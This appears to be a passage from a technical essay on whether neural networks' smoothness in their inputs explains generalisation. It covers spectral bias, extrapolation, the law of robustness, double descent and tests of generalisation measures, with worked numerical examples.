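We can measure a camera's angle, a room's brightness or a floor's friction without knowing what a model will do. The best example supporting the manifold hypothesis, photographs of one rigid object, relies on such parameters. However, a small physical change can have a large effect. The falling ball reverses direction over a centimetre, and the weather amplifies disturbances far too small to measure. To combine several parameters, we must also decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as a metre of movement, and someone could adjust that choice afterwards to suit the results. Nobody has a list of such parameters for the meaning of a sentence.

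#### Distances chosen or learned from data

Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues compared 15 measures of molecular distance on potency data for three proteins. They treat an activity cliff as a place where the difference in potency is large relative to the distance, which makes it steep in the Lipschitz sense. Whether something counts as a cliff therefore depends on the distance measure. In one set of 1,924 molecules, the number of cliffs among pairs at least 90% similar ranged from 142 under one measure to 7,903 under another.

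They also checked whether close pairs tend to have similar potencies, as they should under a good distance measure. On their scale, 0 means that close pairs differ greatly in potency as often as other pairs do, and values nearer 1 are better. The measure with the best overall record scored only 0.077, 0.030 and 0.014 on the three proteins, and it couldn't distinguish stereoisomers at all. No measure did best on every test.

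A network can instead learn a distance during training. In *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, Surendran and Miranda-Quintana (2026) used van Tilborg and colleagues' 30 data sets to train networks to place molecules of similar potency close together internally and those of different potency far apart. They examined the internal positions of the cliff test molecules for one protein and found that distance tracked differences in potency, which it did not after ordinary training. Across the 30 data sets, some versions of the method slightly reduced errors on cliff molecules, but potency predictions were not clearly more accurate overall.

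## How trained networks behave between and beyond their training data

A right answer at a training example carries over to nearby inputs only if the model has a small Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training doesn't require one. The loss depends only on the model's outputs at the training examples, so a model could fit all of them and still vary widely between them. Trained networks usually don't, in large part because of gradient descent. This standard training method repeatedly adjusts a network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

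### Slow variation comes first

Adding up waves of different frequencies can produce almost any curve. Neural networks tend to fit the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones, which is called spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on the sum of ten sine waves, with 5, 10, 15 and so on to 50 cycles between x = 0 and x = 1. The network learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

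Rahaman and colleagues explain this through the network's weights. A network needs large weights to produce the steep slopes of a fast wave, and gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually. Fast waves also need more precisely tuned weights. When Rahaman and colleagues randomly changed the weights of a trained network, its fast waves deteriorated much more than its slow ones.

For extremely wide networks there is a more exact account. The difference between the network's output and the target splits into separate components. As Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, set out, the size e of each component obeys

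de/dt = −λ · e,

where t is training time and λ is a constant that differs between components. After time t, a fraction exp(−λt) of the error remains. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, give the constants for a two-layer network with inputs spread evenly around a circle. The components are then waves. Up to a common factor, λ is 1/π² + 1/8 for a wave with one cycle around the circle, and 1/(π²q²) for a wave with q cycles, if q is odd and at least 3.

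Suppose a network is trained on plenty of samples of the target sin θ + sin 11θ. The rate constants are 0.226 for sin θ and 0.00084 for sin 11θ, so the error in sin θ shrinks about 270 times as fast. By the time the network has learned 99% of sin θ, it has learned only 2% of sin 11θ.

The same preference for slow waves determines what the network outputs between samples when they are scarce. Suppose we record a single wave at ten angles (0°, 36°, 72° and so on). At each of them, sin 11θ equals sin θ, because 11θ and θ differ by a whole number of turns, so both waves fit the data perfectly. If the network outputs zero before training, the constants above imply that its trained curve is 98.5% slow wave, plus traces of faster ones. At 90°, midway between two samples, it outputs about 0.98. That is nearly right if the target is sin θ, which equals 1 there, but wrong by almost 2 if the target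 is sin 11θ, which equals −1.

Ordinary training favours functions that are smooth between samples, although it can't provide evidence that the target is smooth. This preference is useful when the high-frequency variation in the data is noise. Rahaman and colleagues added waves of noise to the labels of handwritten digits. Low-frequency noise damaged the network's performance on clean labels. High-frequency noise hardly affected its best performance, because the network fitted the true labels first, but performance got worse as training continued and the network fitted the noise too.

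The best time to stop training early differs between regions where the training data are dense and regions where they are sparse. Basri and colleagues show that the time needed to learn a wave on the circle is proportional to κ²/p, where κ is the wave's frequency and p is the local density of training data. A wave with ten cycles in a dense region therefore takes as long to learn as a wave with one cycle where the data are 100 times sparser. By the time the network has learned the low-frequency pattern in the sparse region, it may already have fitted high-frequency noise in the dense one.

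#### How general the bias is

The exact theory covers only some networks. The overview *Spectral methods* (2026) describes it as an explanation "for certain situations", and the constants above apply to networks so wide that λ stays fixed during training.

Designers can weaken spectral bias through their choice of activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the strength of the bias depends crucially on this function, and functions with kinks weaken it. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports weaker spectral bias in networks that learn the shapes of their activation functions. It adds that using too fine a grid to represent those shapes may make the network more sensitive to noise.

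Jiang and colleagues changed the optimiser instead. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, which accounts for the curvature of the loss, replaces each λ with λ/(μ + λ), where the user chooses μ. If μ equals the fast wave's constant in the example above, the slow wave's error shrinks only twice as fast as the fast wave's, rather than 270 times as fast. In a test on handwritten digits with unusually large initial weights, networks trained with this method began to generalise sooner than those trained with standard optimisers, but ended with lower test accuracy. This is only mild evidence that the bias helps, because changing the optimiser altered more than the order in which the network learned frequencies.

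A related imbalance appears in current image generators. Degeorge, Couairon and colleagues (2026) compared generated pictures with real photographs in *Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching*. They found that slow and medium variation in brightness was about 20% too strong in the generated pictures, and the finest detail was nearly 60% too weak. Frequency here describes how brightness varies across the generated picture, not how the network's output varies with its input. The usual loss is also partly responsible, because most of the energy in a photograph is in slow variation, which therefore dominates the error that training tries to reduce.

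### Are new inputs between the old ones?

With a single input variable, a new input usually falls between two training inputs, and a curve that changes slowly from one to the other is a natural guess for the output. With more variables, the standard meaning of "between" is inside the convex hull, the smallest region without holes or dents that contains every training input. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

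When data has many dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the convex hull of the existing points tends to 0 if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d existing points, and to 1 if there are more. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

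They found the same pattern in real images, even when they replaced the pixels with a trained network's internal features. With ten of the network's 512 features, 90% of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Even if the manifold hypothesis holds and the data lie on a low-dimensional surface, new points can still fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues show that whether new points are likely to fall inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on the dimension of the surface. For example, if the training points lie on a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their hull unless it coincides with one of them, however many training points there are.

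The circle also shows why hull membership is the wrong test of nearness. The new point is at most 0.000005 outside the hull and within 0.0032 of a training point. The centre is inside the hull but a full radius away from every training point. For a smooth model, the training data therefore provide good evidence about the new point but hardly any about the centre.

Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that hull membership doesn't indicate how well a model will do. Their target was the belief that networks succeed because they interpolate between examples, and the theorem is a good argument against that belief. It doesn't count against the smoothness view, which needs training examples nearby rather than all around. (The covering argument, which shows that nearby examples are scarce in many dimensions too, is a more serious problem for that view.)

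Other researchers have looked for a less strict test. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie outside the hull even with 64 features, but only to a limited extent. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) concerns programs that search for the best input to a learned function and must avoid inputs where the function is unreliable. It discusses enlarging the hull, since the ordinary one may be too conservative. On the circle, a tiny enlargement would admit every new point, but it would still wrongly admit the centre. A test based on distance to the nearest training examples would exclude the centre, given a suitable measure of distance.

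### Straight lines far from the data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output is therefore linear except at one kink, and the output of a network of ReLUs is made of linear pieces. Along any line leading away from the data, the network's output eventually has no more kinks and continues in a straight line.

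Knowing that there are finitely many pieces isn't enough to work out how soon this happens. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope of a very wide two-layer network along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with the remaining variation in slope shrinking in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments with networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation in the outputs just outside the range of the training data.

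Suppose the target is x² and the training inputs lie between −1 and 1. Here is a hand-built network with four units:

f(x) = 0.5 · max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.5 · max(0, −x) + max(0, −x − 0.5).

The network's output equals x² at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and is never wrong by more than 0.0625 between those points. At x = 3, the first two units contribute 1.5 and 2.5 and the others contribute nothing, so the output is 4 instead of the correct 9.

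Fitting the target more closely inside the training range barely improves the prediction outside it. With a kink every 0.1, the largest error between −1 and 1 falls to 0.0025, but the output at 3 rises only to 4.8. Even if the network matched the target's slope of 2 at the edge of the data, its output at 3 would be only 5. The error comes from a difference in slope rather than a jump, because beyond the data the network is less steep than the target, which has a slope of 6 at x = 3.

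Straight-line extrapolation can work for a linear target, but Xu and colleagues found that the training data must cover every direction from the origin. If one input never varied in training, or took only positive values, the network could extrapolate with the wrong slope. For curved targets, designers can build matching curvature into the network. Two-layer networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic targets well, but four-layer networks of the same units did not, because each extra layer squares the result again and produces higher powers.

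Far from their training data, the outputs of networks with a layer-normalisation step level off. If a distant input makes all of a layer's values ten times larger, the standard deviation by which the network divides them is also ten times larger, so the result hardly changes. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its output bounded at any distance from the data, on average over random initial weights. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In tests on simple curves, including a quadratic, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

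This is useful protection for something like a robot arm, which could do damage if an unusually bright camera image produced an extreme voltage, but it doesn't make the output accurate. In the example above, a network that levelled off at 1 would be wrong by 8 at x = 3, a larger error than the straight line gives.

### Drift towards a constant

When image classifiers are given unfamiliar pictures, their outputs often become less extreme. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that predictions drift towards the best constant prediction, the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a network that minimises squared error, this is the average of the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on equal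 numbers of images of each of the ten digits would drift towards giving every digit a probability of 10%.

They tested this on eight data sets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a set of new inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell those inputs apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions were, on average, to the best constant prediction.

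During training, each layer's weights come to respond mainly to the few directions in which the internal values of the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input produces values that lie largely outside those directions, so the signal fades as it passes through the layers. What remains comes mainly from the biases, which each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant output.

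A developer can make this output cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the inputs became less familiar, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining, so the system declined more often. An ordinary classifier, which cannot decline, kept naming classes.

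Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method moved a digit classifier's predictions further from it, and the signal inside the network grew stronger instead of fading. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the photographs were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can still happen to activate the directions to which a network is sensitive.

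#### When each pattern applies

A linear model with two inputs can show both patterns. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 0.5, and suppose all the training inputs lie near (1, 0), where f is 2.5. The point (0.1, 0.995) is as far from the origin but in a very different direction, and f drops to 0.7, close to the bias of 0.5. If we multiply that point by 100, f rises to 20.5.

The signal fades when an input is unfamiliar in kind but ordinary in size. Unfamiliar photographs are usually like this, because their pixel values stay within a fixed range. The output grows when an input is larger than anything in the training data, as can happen with a sensor reading, a price or the length of a protein. Kang and colleagues prove their result for inputs of length at most 1, whereas Xu and colleagues prove theirs for inputs whose length increases without limit. Layer normalisation removes most of the effect of size,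 so it prevents the unlimited growth. It does not prevent the drift, which Kang and colleagues also observed in networks with layer normalisation.

### Steadiness near the training data

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how steady networks are at and around real images. Their main measure uses the input-output Jacobian, the table of all the slopes of the outputs with respect to the inputs. If pᵢ is the probability that a network gives to class i, and xⱼ is the value of pixel j, the entry in row i and column j is

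Jᵢⱼ = ∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ.

The size of the table, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If we add faint random noise with standard deviation s to every pixel, the output typically changes by about s · ‖J‖, averaged over directions. In an image with 3,072 values, a change of the same length in the worst direction could move the output up to about 55 times as far.

Novak and colleagues trained thousands of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, on four image data sets. They varied the depth, width, optimiser and other settings. Most of their comparisons included only networks that fitted their training labels perfectly, so differences in test accuracy were differences in the generalisation gap. On all four data sets, networks with a smaller average ‖J‖ on test images tended to have a smaller gap.

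They also compared pairs of networks that differed in one respect. The gap and ‖J‖ were both smaller when the network was trained on true rather than random labels, was trained with shifted copies of the images added, used ReLUs rather than units that saturate, or was trained on small batches rather than the whole data set at once. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends the comparison to convolutional networks with a related measure. Than's 2025 bound, which depends on local Lipschitz constants where the data fall, gives a theoretical reason to expect such a link.

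To find out how far this steadiness extends, Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm ‖J‖ along ellipses through the space of possible images. On ellipses that passed through three training digits, ‖J‖ fell sharply near each digit and rose again in the blends between them. It rose less when all three were examples of the same digit, because their blends still look somewhat like that digit. On ellipses through random points, ‖J‖ stayed roughly uniform.

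Part of this dip reflects confidence. With two classes, the slope of the probability p equals the slope of the underlying score multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.999, so for an equally steep score, ‖J‖ is about 250 times smaller at the higher probability. The network was confident about some of the test images it misclassified, which helps to explain why their ‖J‖ was far smaller than that of correctly classified images. The factor may also explain how, as inputs move away from the data, predictions can drift towards a constant without becoming less sensitive to small changes, since p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

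Confidence can't account for the whole result, though. Novak and colleagues also counted how often each ellipse crossed from one of the network's linear pieces to another. This count doesn't depend on p, and it was also lower near the training digits.

### Showing that a model is smooth where nobody has sampled

None of these tendencies establishes how a particular model behaves where it had no training data. Rahaman and colleagues trained two networks on points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane. The networks differed only in their random initial weights. Both labelled the points on the curve almost perfectly, but their predictions differed markedly elsewhere, so their accuracy on the curve was no evidence of how either behaved away from it.

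Measuring a model's slope requires no labels, so anyone with access to the model can do it in the unsampled region. But a measured slope gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. With the steep S-curve, 100 random inputs between −1 and 1 all miss the steep stretch about 60% of the time, and in hundreds of dimensions a steep region can be far harder to find. Searching deliberately for steep regions is a stronger test, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

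Proving that a model is smooth across a region requires an upper limit on its slope at every point there, and that limit has to come from the model's weights. ReLU networks have no single slope at their kinks, but Luo and colleagues describe a generalised gradient that includes the slopes on all sides of a kink, so the same approach works for them. In the four-unit network above, two units are active and two are inactive at every x greater than 0.5. The slope there is therefore exactly 1.5, which proves that the network is smooth at any distance beyond its data. A large network has too many linear pieces to list, so a proof has to use looser bounds, which prove smoothness only if they are small.

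A network can be provably smooth and still inaccurate. The four-unit network provably has a slope of 1.5 from x = 1 to x = 3, but its output at x = 3 is wrong by 5. Nobody could discover this error from the network's weights and training data alone. They would also need a labelled example from beyond the training data, or independent knowledge that the target keeps getting steeper.

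## Whether larger networks are smoother, and whether smoothness predicts test accuracy

Noisy labels force a model to be steep where training inputs are close together, but close pairs are rare in high dimensions. If we draw 60,000 random points from a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, nearly all pairs are about 1.41 apart and practically none are closer than 1. However we label those points with +1 and −1, some function with a Lipschitz constant below 2 fits the labels. A network with few parameters (adjustable weights) may be unable to represent that function, so the smoothest possible fit depends on the network's size.

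### The law of robustness

Suppose we fit a model with p parameters to n examples whose inputs have d dimensions, and the recorded answers contain noise with variance σ². A model that returned the noise-free answers would have an average squared error of about σ² on these examples. If the error is at most σ² − ε, for some ε above zero, the model has fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that, with high probability, every such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

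(ε/σ) · √(nd/p).

"Of the order of" leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors, so the formula shows how the limit scales but doesn't give exact values. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 28 if p equals n, about 6.9 if p is one million, and 1 if p equals nd, which is about 47 million. Fitting the data smoothly takes d times as many parameters as the roughly n unknowns normally needed to solve n equations.

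The law assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Formally, for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by t or more is at most

2 · exp(−d · t² / (2cL²)),

where c is a number that depends on the distribution. The uniform distribution on a sphere has this property. In 784 dimensions, the first coordinate of a point on the sphere can be anything from −1 to 1, but its typical size is only 1/28, or about 0.036, because the squares of all 784 coordinates add up to 1. With c = 1, L = 1 and t = 0.2, the formula gives a probability of about 3 in ten million. With L = 10 it gives a number above 1, which rules out nothing.

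The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses of +1 and −1. Take one function f, chosen before anyone sees the data. If its average is zero or below, it has to exceed that average by at least 1 at every input labelled +1. (If its average is above zero, the same argument works for the inputs labelled −1.) By isoperimetry, the probability of this at a single input is at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. About half of the n inputs have the label in question, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a set of N such functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most

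N · exp(−nd/L²).

This is tiny unless the logarithm of N is at least nd/L². If we round each of a network's p parameters to a fixed number of digits, the logarithm of the number of functions it can represent is roughly proportional to p. So p must be at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

The rounding step needs a limit on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with unlimited weights for which the law fails. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with any weights, up to one logarithmic factor.

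### What extra parameters permit

The law sets a lower limit on steepness, so extra parameters permit a smoother fit without ensuring one. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough for a smooth fit, using a function that stores the training data. They place a bump around each training input, with a height equal to that input's label, that falls to zero at a distance of 1. Since the training inputs are more than 1 apart, no bump affects the value at another training input, and the sum of the bumps fits every label with a small Lipschitz constant. This function takes n(d + 1) parameters, or 47.1 million in the example above.

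A new point from the same sphere is about 1.41 from every training input. This is outside all the bumps, so the function outputs zero for almost every new input. It has plenty of parameters, is smooth and fits the training data perfectly, but it doesn't generalise.

Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can avoid being steep if training stops before it fits the noise. They also note that a function can fit the noise while its average squared slope is exponentially small, because the law restricts only the steepest slope. The more plausible version of the smoothness view, which requires the loss to change little on average, therefore doesn't require nd parameters.

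Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real networks, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In other researchers' experiments on MNIST, accuracy under adversarial changes jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around 3 million. Handwritten digits probably vary in far fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, so Bubeck and Sellke replace d with an effective dimension of 15 to 150. That puts nd at roughly 1 to 10 million, which is at least near the range where accuracy rose.

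For ImageNet, they estimate that good robust networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The estimate depends heavily on its inputs, which are 14 million images and an effective dimension of around 2,000. With the 1,281,167 images of the standard training set and a published estimate of about 40 dimensions, which they also cite, the product of the two (nd) is only about 51 million, and existing networks already had more parameters than that.

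### Data without isoperimetry

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a weaker lower limit, of the order of ε · √(n/p), for any distribution of inputs within a ball of radius 1. The factor d disappears because, without isoperimetry, a smooth function can vary a lot between typical inputs, which makes noise easier to fit. With p = n, the square root falls from 28 to 1 in the earlier example. Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough, and they mention that networks with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. Their theorem leaves this possible but doesn't show that a smoother fit exists.

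Wu and colleagues also prove a limit of order ε · n^(1/d) that applies to models of any size. When there are many examples in few dimensions, inputs crowd together and close neighbours have different noise in their labels, so adding parameters cannot help. For 60,000 examples, n^(1/d) is 3.0 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in 784, so the limit matters only if the effective dimension is low. They conclude that using fewer examples may improve robustness when a data set is very large for its dimension. I would restrict that advice to models that fit the noise, since other models can use more data to average it out.

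*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves that the original limit also holds in an intermediate case, where smooth functions of the inputs can vary somewhat more than isoperimetry allows. The result requires an extra condition on the complexity of the set of models.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to robust generalisation, which is whether a model that withstands small changes to its training inputs also withstands them on new inputs from the same source. Let R be the model's average squared error on the training data, and suppose someone can move each input by up to ρ. The error at any input then grows by at most L · ρ, so the robust training loss is at most

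(√R + L · ρ)².

On new inputs, no model can have an expected squared error below σ², because the noise in their labels is unpredictable. If σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is at most 0.09 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth model that has fitted noise will therefore look more robust on the training data than it is on new data. This gap arises because new labels don't repeat the noise the model fitted, and it doesn't depend on small changes to the inputs. With ρ = 0, the lower bound on the gap rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

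More and colleagues use gaps like this to derive a limit on the Lipschitz constant of the same order as Wu and colleagues' n^(1/d). When they consider only functions with a small loss, the limit also depends on ρ.

### A version for classifiers

The law uses the Lipschitz constant, which is no use for a classifier's labels, since these jump at the decision boundary. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with class stability, the average input margin over the source of the data. They consider a finite set of classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size. Suppose even the best classifier in the set has an error rate of at least ε on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than that best rate by ε or more, it must have fitted noise, and its class stability is then at most of the order of

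(1/ε) · √(p/(nd)),

under mild conditions on the shape of the classes and with p at least n. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 0.036 if p equals n and 1 if p equals nd. On inputs of length 1, a classifier with few parameters that fits noise therefore has a boundary very close to typical inputs.

Because a network's weights vary continuously, rounding them can change the classifier completely. For example, the score might be w · tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero at x = 0. Changing w from 0.001 to −0.001 reverses every label, although the boundary stays at x = 0 and the input margins don't change. To exclude such cases, von Berg and colleagues use the average safe radius, which they call normalised co-stability. It can't exceed class stability, and they prove a limit on it that scales in the same way.

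They then trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until each fitted at least 99% of its training labels. To estimate class stability, they attacked each image with larger and larger changes until the network's prediction changed. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both class stability and the average safe radius rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. The size of the weights didn't follow test accuracy in this way. Class stability also rose with width in the convolutional networks, and in MNIST networks whose scores are discontinuous because their units output only 0 or 1.

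The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, so they are weak examples of networks that generalise. An attack can also miss the nearest misclassified input, and the measured class stability would then be too high. If wider networks are harder to attack for a reason other than greater stability, part of the trend could be an artefact.

### Double descent

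In trained networks, measured steepness first rises with network size and then falls, following a pattern in test error called double descent. Theorems about what a network of a given size can represent don't establish what training produces.

In double descent, test error falls at first as networks grow, because very small networks can't capture the regularities in the data. It then climbs to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can only just fit all its training data. Beyond the threshold, it falls again.

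A linear model with a single training example shows how extra parameters can produce a smoother fit. Suppose the example has a first feature of 0.1, a second feature of 1 and a label of 1. A model that uses only the first feature needs a weight of 10 to fit the label, so its Lipschitz constant, which is the length of its weight vector, is 10. A model that uses both features can fit the label with weights of 0.099 and 0.990, which gives a Lipschitz constant of 0.995. The weights 10 and 0 would also fit the label, so the smoother fit depends on the training method as well as the extra parameter. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits.

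Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The steepest slope at any training image, the average slope and the layer-by-layer upper bound all rose until the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as the test loss did. They found similar patterns in other kinds of network and when they trained with squared error. Squared error ties the outputs to fixed target values, so the fall in steepness can't just be due to wider networks producing smaller scores.

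Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same rise and fall in convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers. In some runs, they randomised up to 20% of the training labels. Their main measure takes the slope in the steepest direction at each training image and calculates the root mean square across images. The law of robustness doesn't predict the trend in this measure, since it concerns only the steepest slope anywhere.

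Label noise affects narrow and wide networks differently. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of CIFAR-10's training labels, a network became steeper while it could still fit them, then smoother again once it no longer could. They compare this with data whose labels are pure noise, where a model too small to memorise them does best by always predicting the average, which has a slope of zero. Wide networks could memorise even fully random labels, and did so more smoothly than narrower ones, so smoothness alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything useful.

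#### Why training might select smooth fits

Gamba and colleagues connect a network's smoothness in its inputs with its insensitivity to changes in its weights. The first layer multiplies the input by a table of weights, so any small change in the input has the same effect as some small change in the table. Suppose the table stretches inputs by a factor of at most 2, and the input has length 10. Moving the input by 0.1 then changes the layer's result by at most 0.2, and a change of size 0.02 in the weights could produce the same result. If the network's output barely responds to small changes in its weights, it must also barely respond to small changes in its training inputs.

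The measured sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly it curves upwards as the weights move away from their trained values, peaked near the interpolation threshold and fell beyond it, as the slopes did. Standard training uses random batches of data, which keep shifting the weights, so it may have trouble settling where the loss is sharply curved. If so, this would help to explain why large networks actually become smoother, which the law of robustness allows but does not guarantee.

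### Why layer-by-layer bounds are so loose

This is hard to test on large networks, because multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overstate the network's true constant. For example, suppose the first layer turns the input (x₁, x₂) into (10x₁, 0.1x₂), and the second turns (u₁, u₂) into (0.1u₁, 10u₂). Each layer has a constant of 10, so the bound is 100. But the two layers together return (x₁, x₂) unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

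The product is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. In the example, the directions are different, and each layer undoes the other's stretching. The error multiplies with depth, so ten such pairs in sequence have a bound of 10^20 and a true constant of 1. The gap of about 40 orders of magnitude that Khromov and Singh found in ResNet-50 is a factor of only about 6.3 per layer over 50 layers.

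Slopes measured at real images are probably much closer to the network's true maximum slope. Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet18 was steepest and measured its slopes at a million blends of them. The slopes at these blends were larger than at ordinary training images, but less than twice as large. However, measuring the slopes at every ImageNet training image for one version of a network takes almost as much computation as training it.

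The bound of 10^264 that Newhouse and colleagues needed to match an ordinary transformer's 39.4% accuracy is also a product of this kind. Slightly less accurate models also had enormous bounds, such as 10^110 at 36.5%. Newhouse's thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (2025), covers much the same experiments. It gives the matching bound as 10^274, and the bound for the model with 21% accuracy as 600 instead of 10, so the exact exponents clearly don't mean much.

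Small bounds were enough for easier tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in Shakespeare's text, and had a lower loss than a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* proves that a class of transformers with limited Lipschitz constants can approximate any function in a suitably constrained space. So restricting the model need not be a problem if the target is smooth. Next-word prediction may not be smooth, since changing a single word can change what should follow.

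Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. Both got about 45% of ordinary test images right, so the bound did not predict test accuracy in this pair. But the classifier with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under adversarial changes.

### Tests of generalisation measures

If smoothness explains generalisation, some measure of it should predict which networks have a small generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained every network to the same loss. They scored each measure by the share of network pairs it ranked in the right order minus the share it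 ranked in the wrong order, so a measure that ranks 70% of pairs correctly scores 0.4.

A measure can score well just by tracking one setting of the network, such as its depth. A measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, scored 0.362. Its score fell to 0.11 when Jiang and colleagues compared only networks that differed in a single setting and averaged the scores over the seven settings.

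Many measures based on the size of the weights had negative scores. The product of the layers' norms, which is the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound, did especially badly, since networks with a larger product tended to have a smaller generalisation gap. The best measures overall were based on sharpness. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) ran a stricter test on 24 measures. Each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

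These results refute the claim that networks generalise because their layer-by-layer bound is small. They are weaker evidence against smoothness itself, because the bound can be dozens of orders of magnitude above the true Lipschitz constant and can change for reasons unrelated to it. Novak and colleagues measured actual slopes at test images and found that smoother networks tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

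But Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that change only one or two settings, since a setting may affect both the measure and the generalisation gap. This applies to the double-descent experiments and to those of von Berg and colleagues, which mainly vary width. Greater width might make networks smoother and help them generalise without the smoothness causing the better generalisation.

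#### Small changes in training

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that many measures change enormously when the network's behaviour barely changes. They trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and tracked the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path through the network. With one common optimiser, the path norm was about 100,000 on small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the sets grew. Reducing the learning rate tenfold brought it back to between 100,000 and a million on small training sets, and it fell by four orders of magnitude as the sets grew. The test error hardly differed between the three versions.

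The measures also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training labels. Zhang and Louis suggest that training keeps enlarging the scores at that stage, even though the predicted labels have mostly stopped changing.

#### Bounds that cover too much

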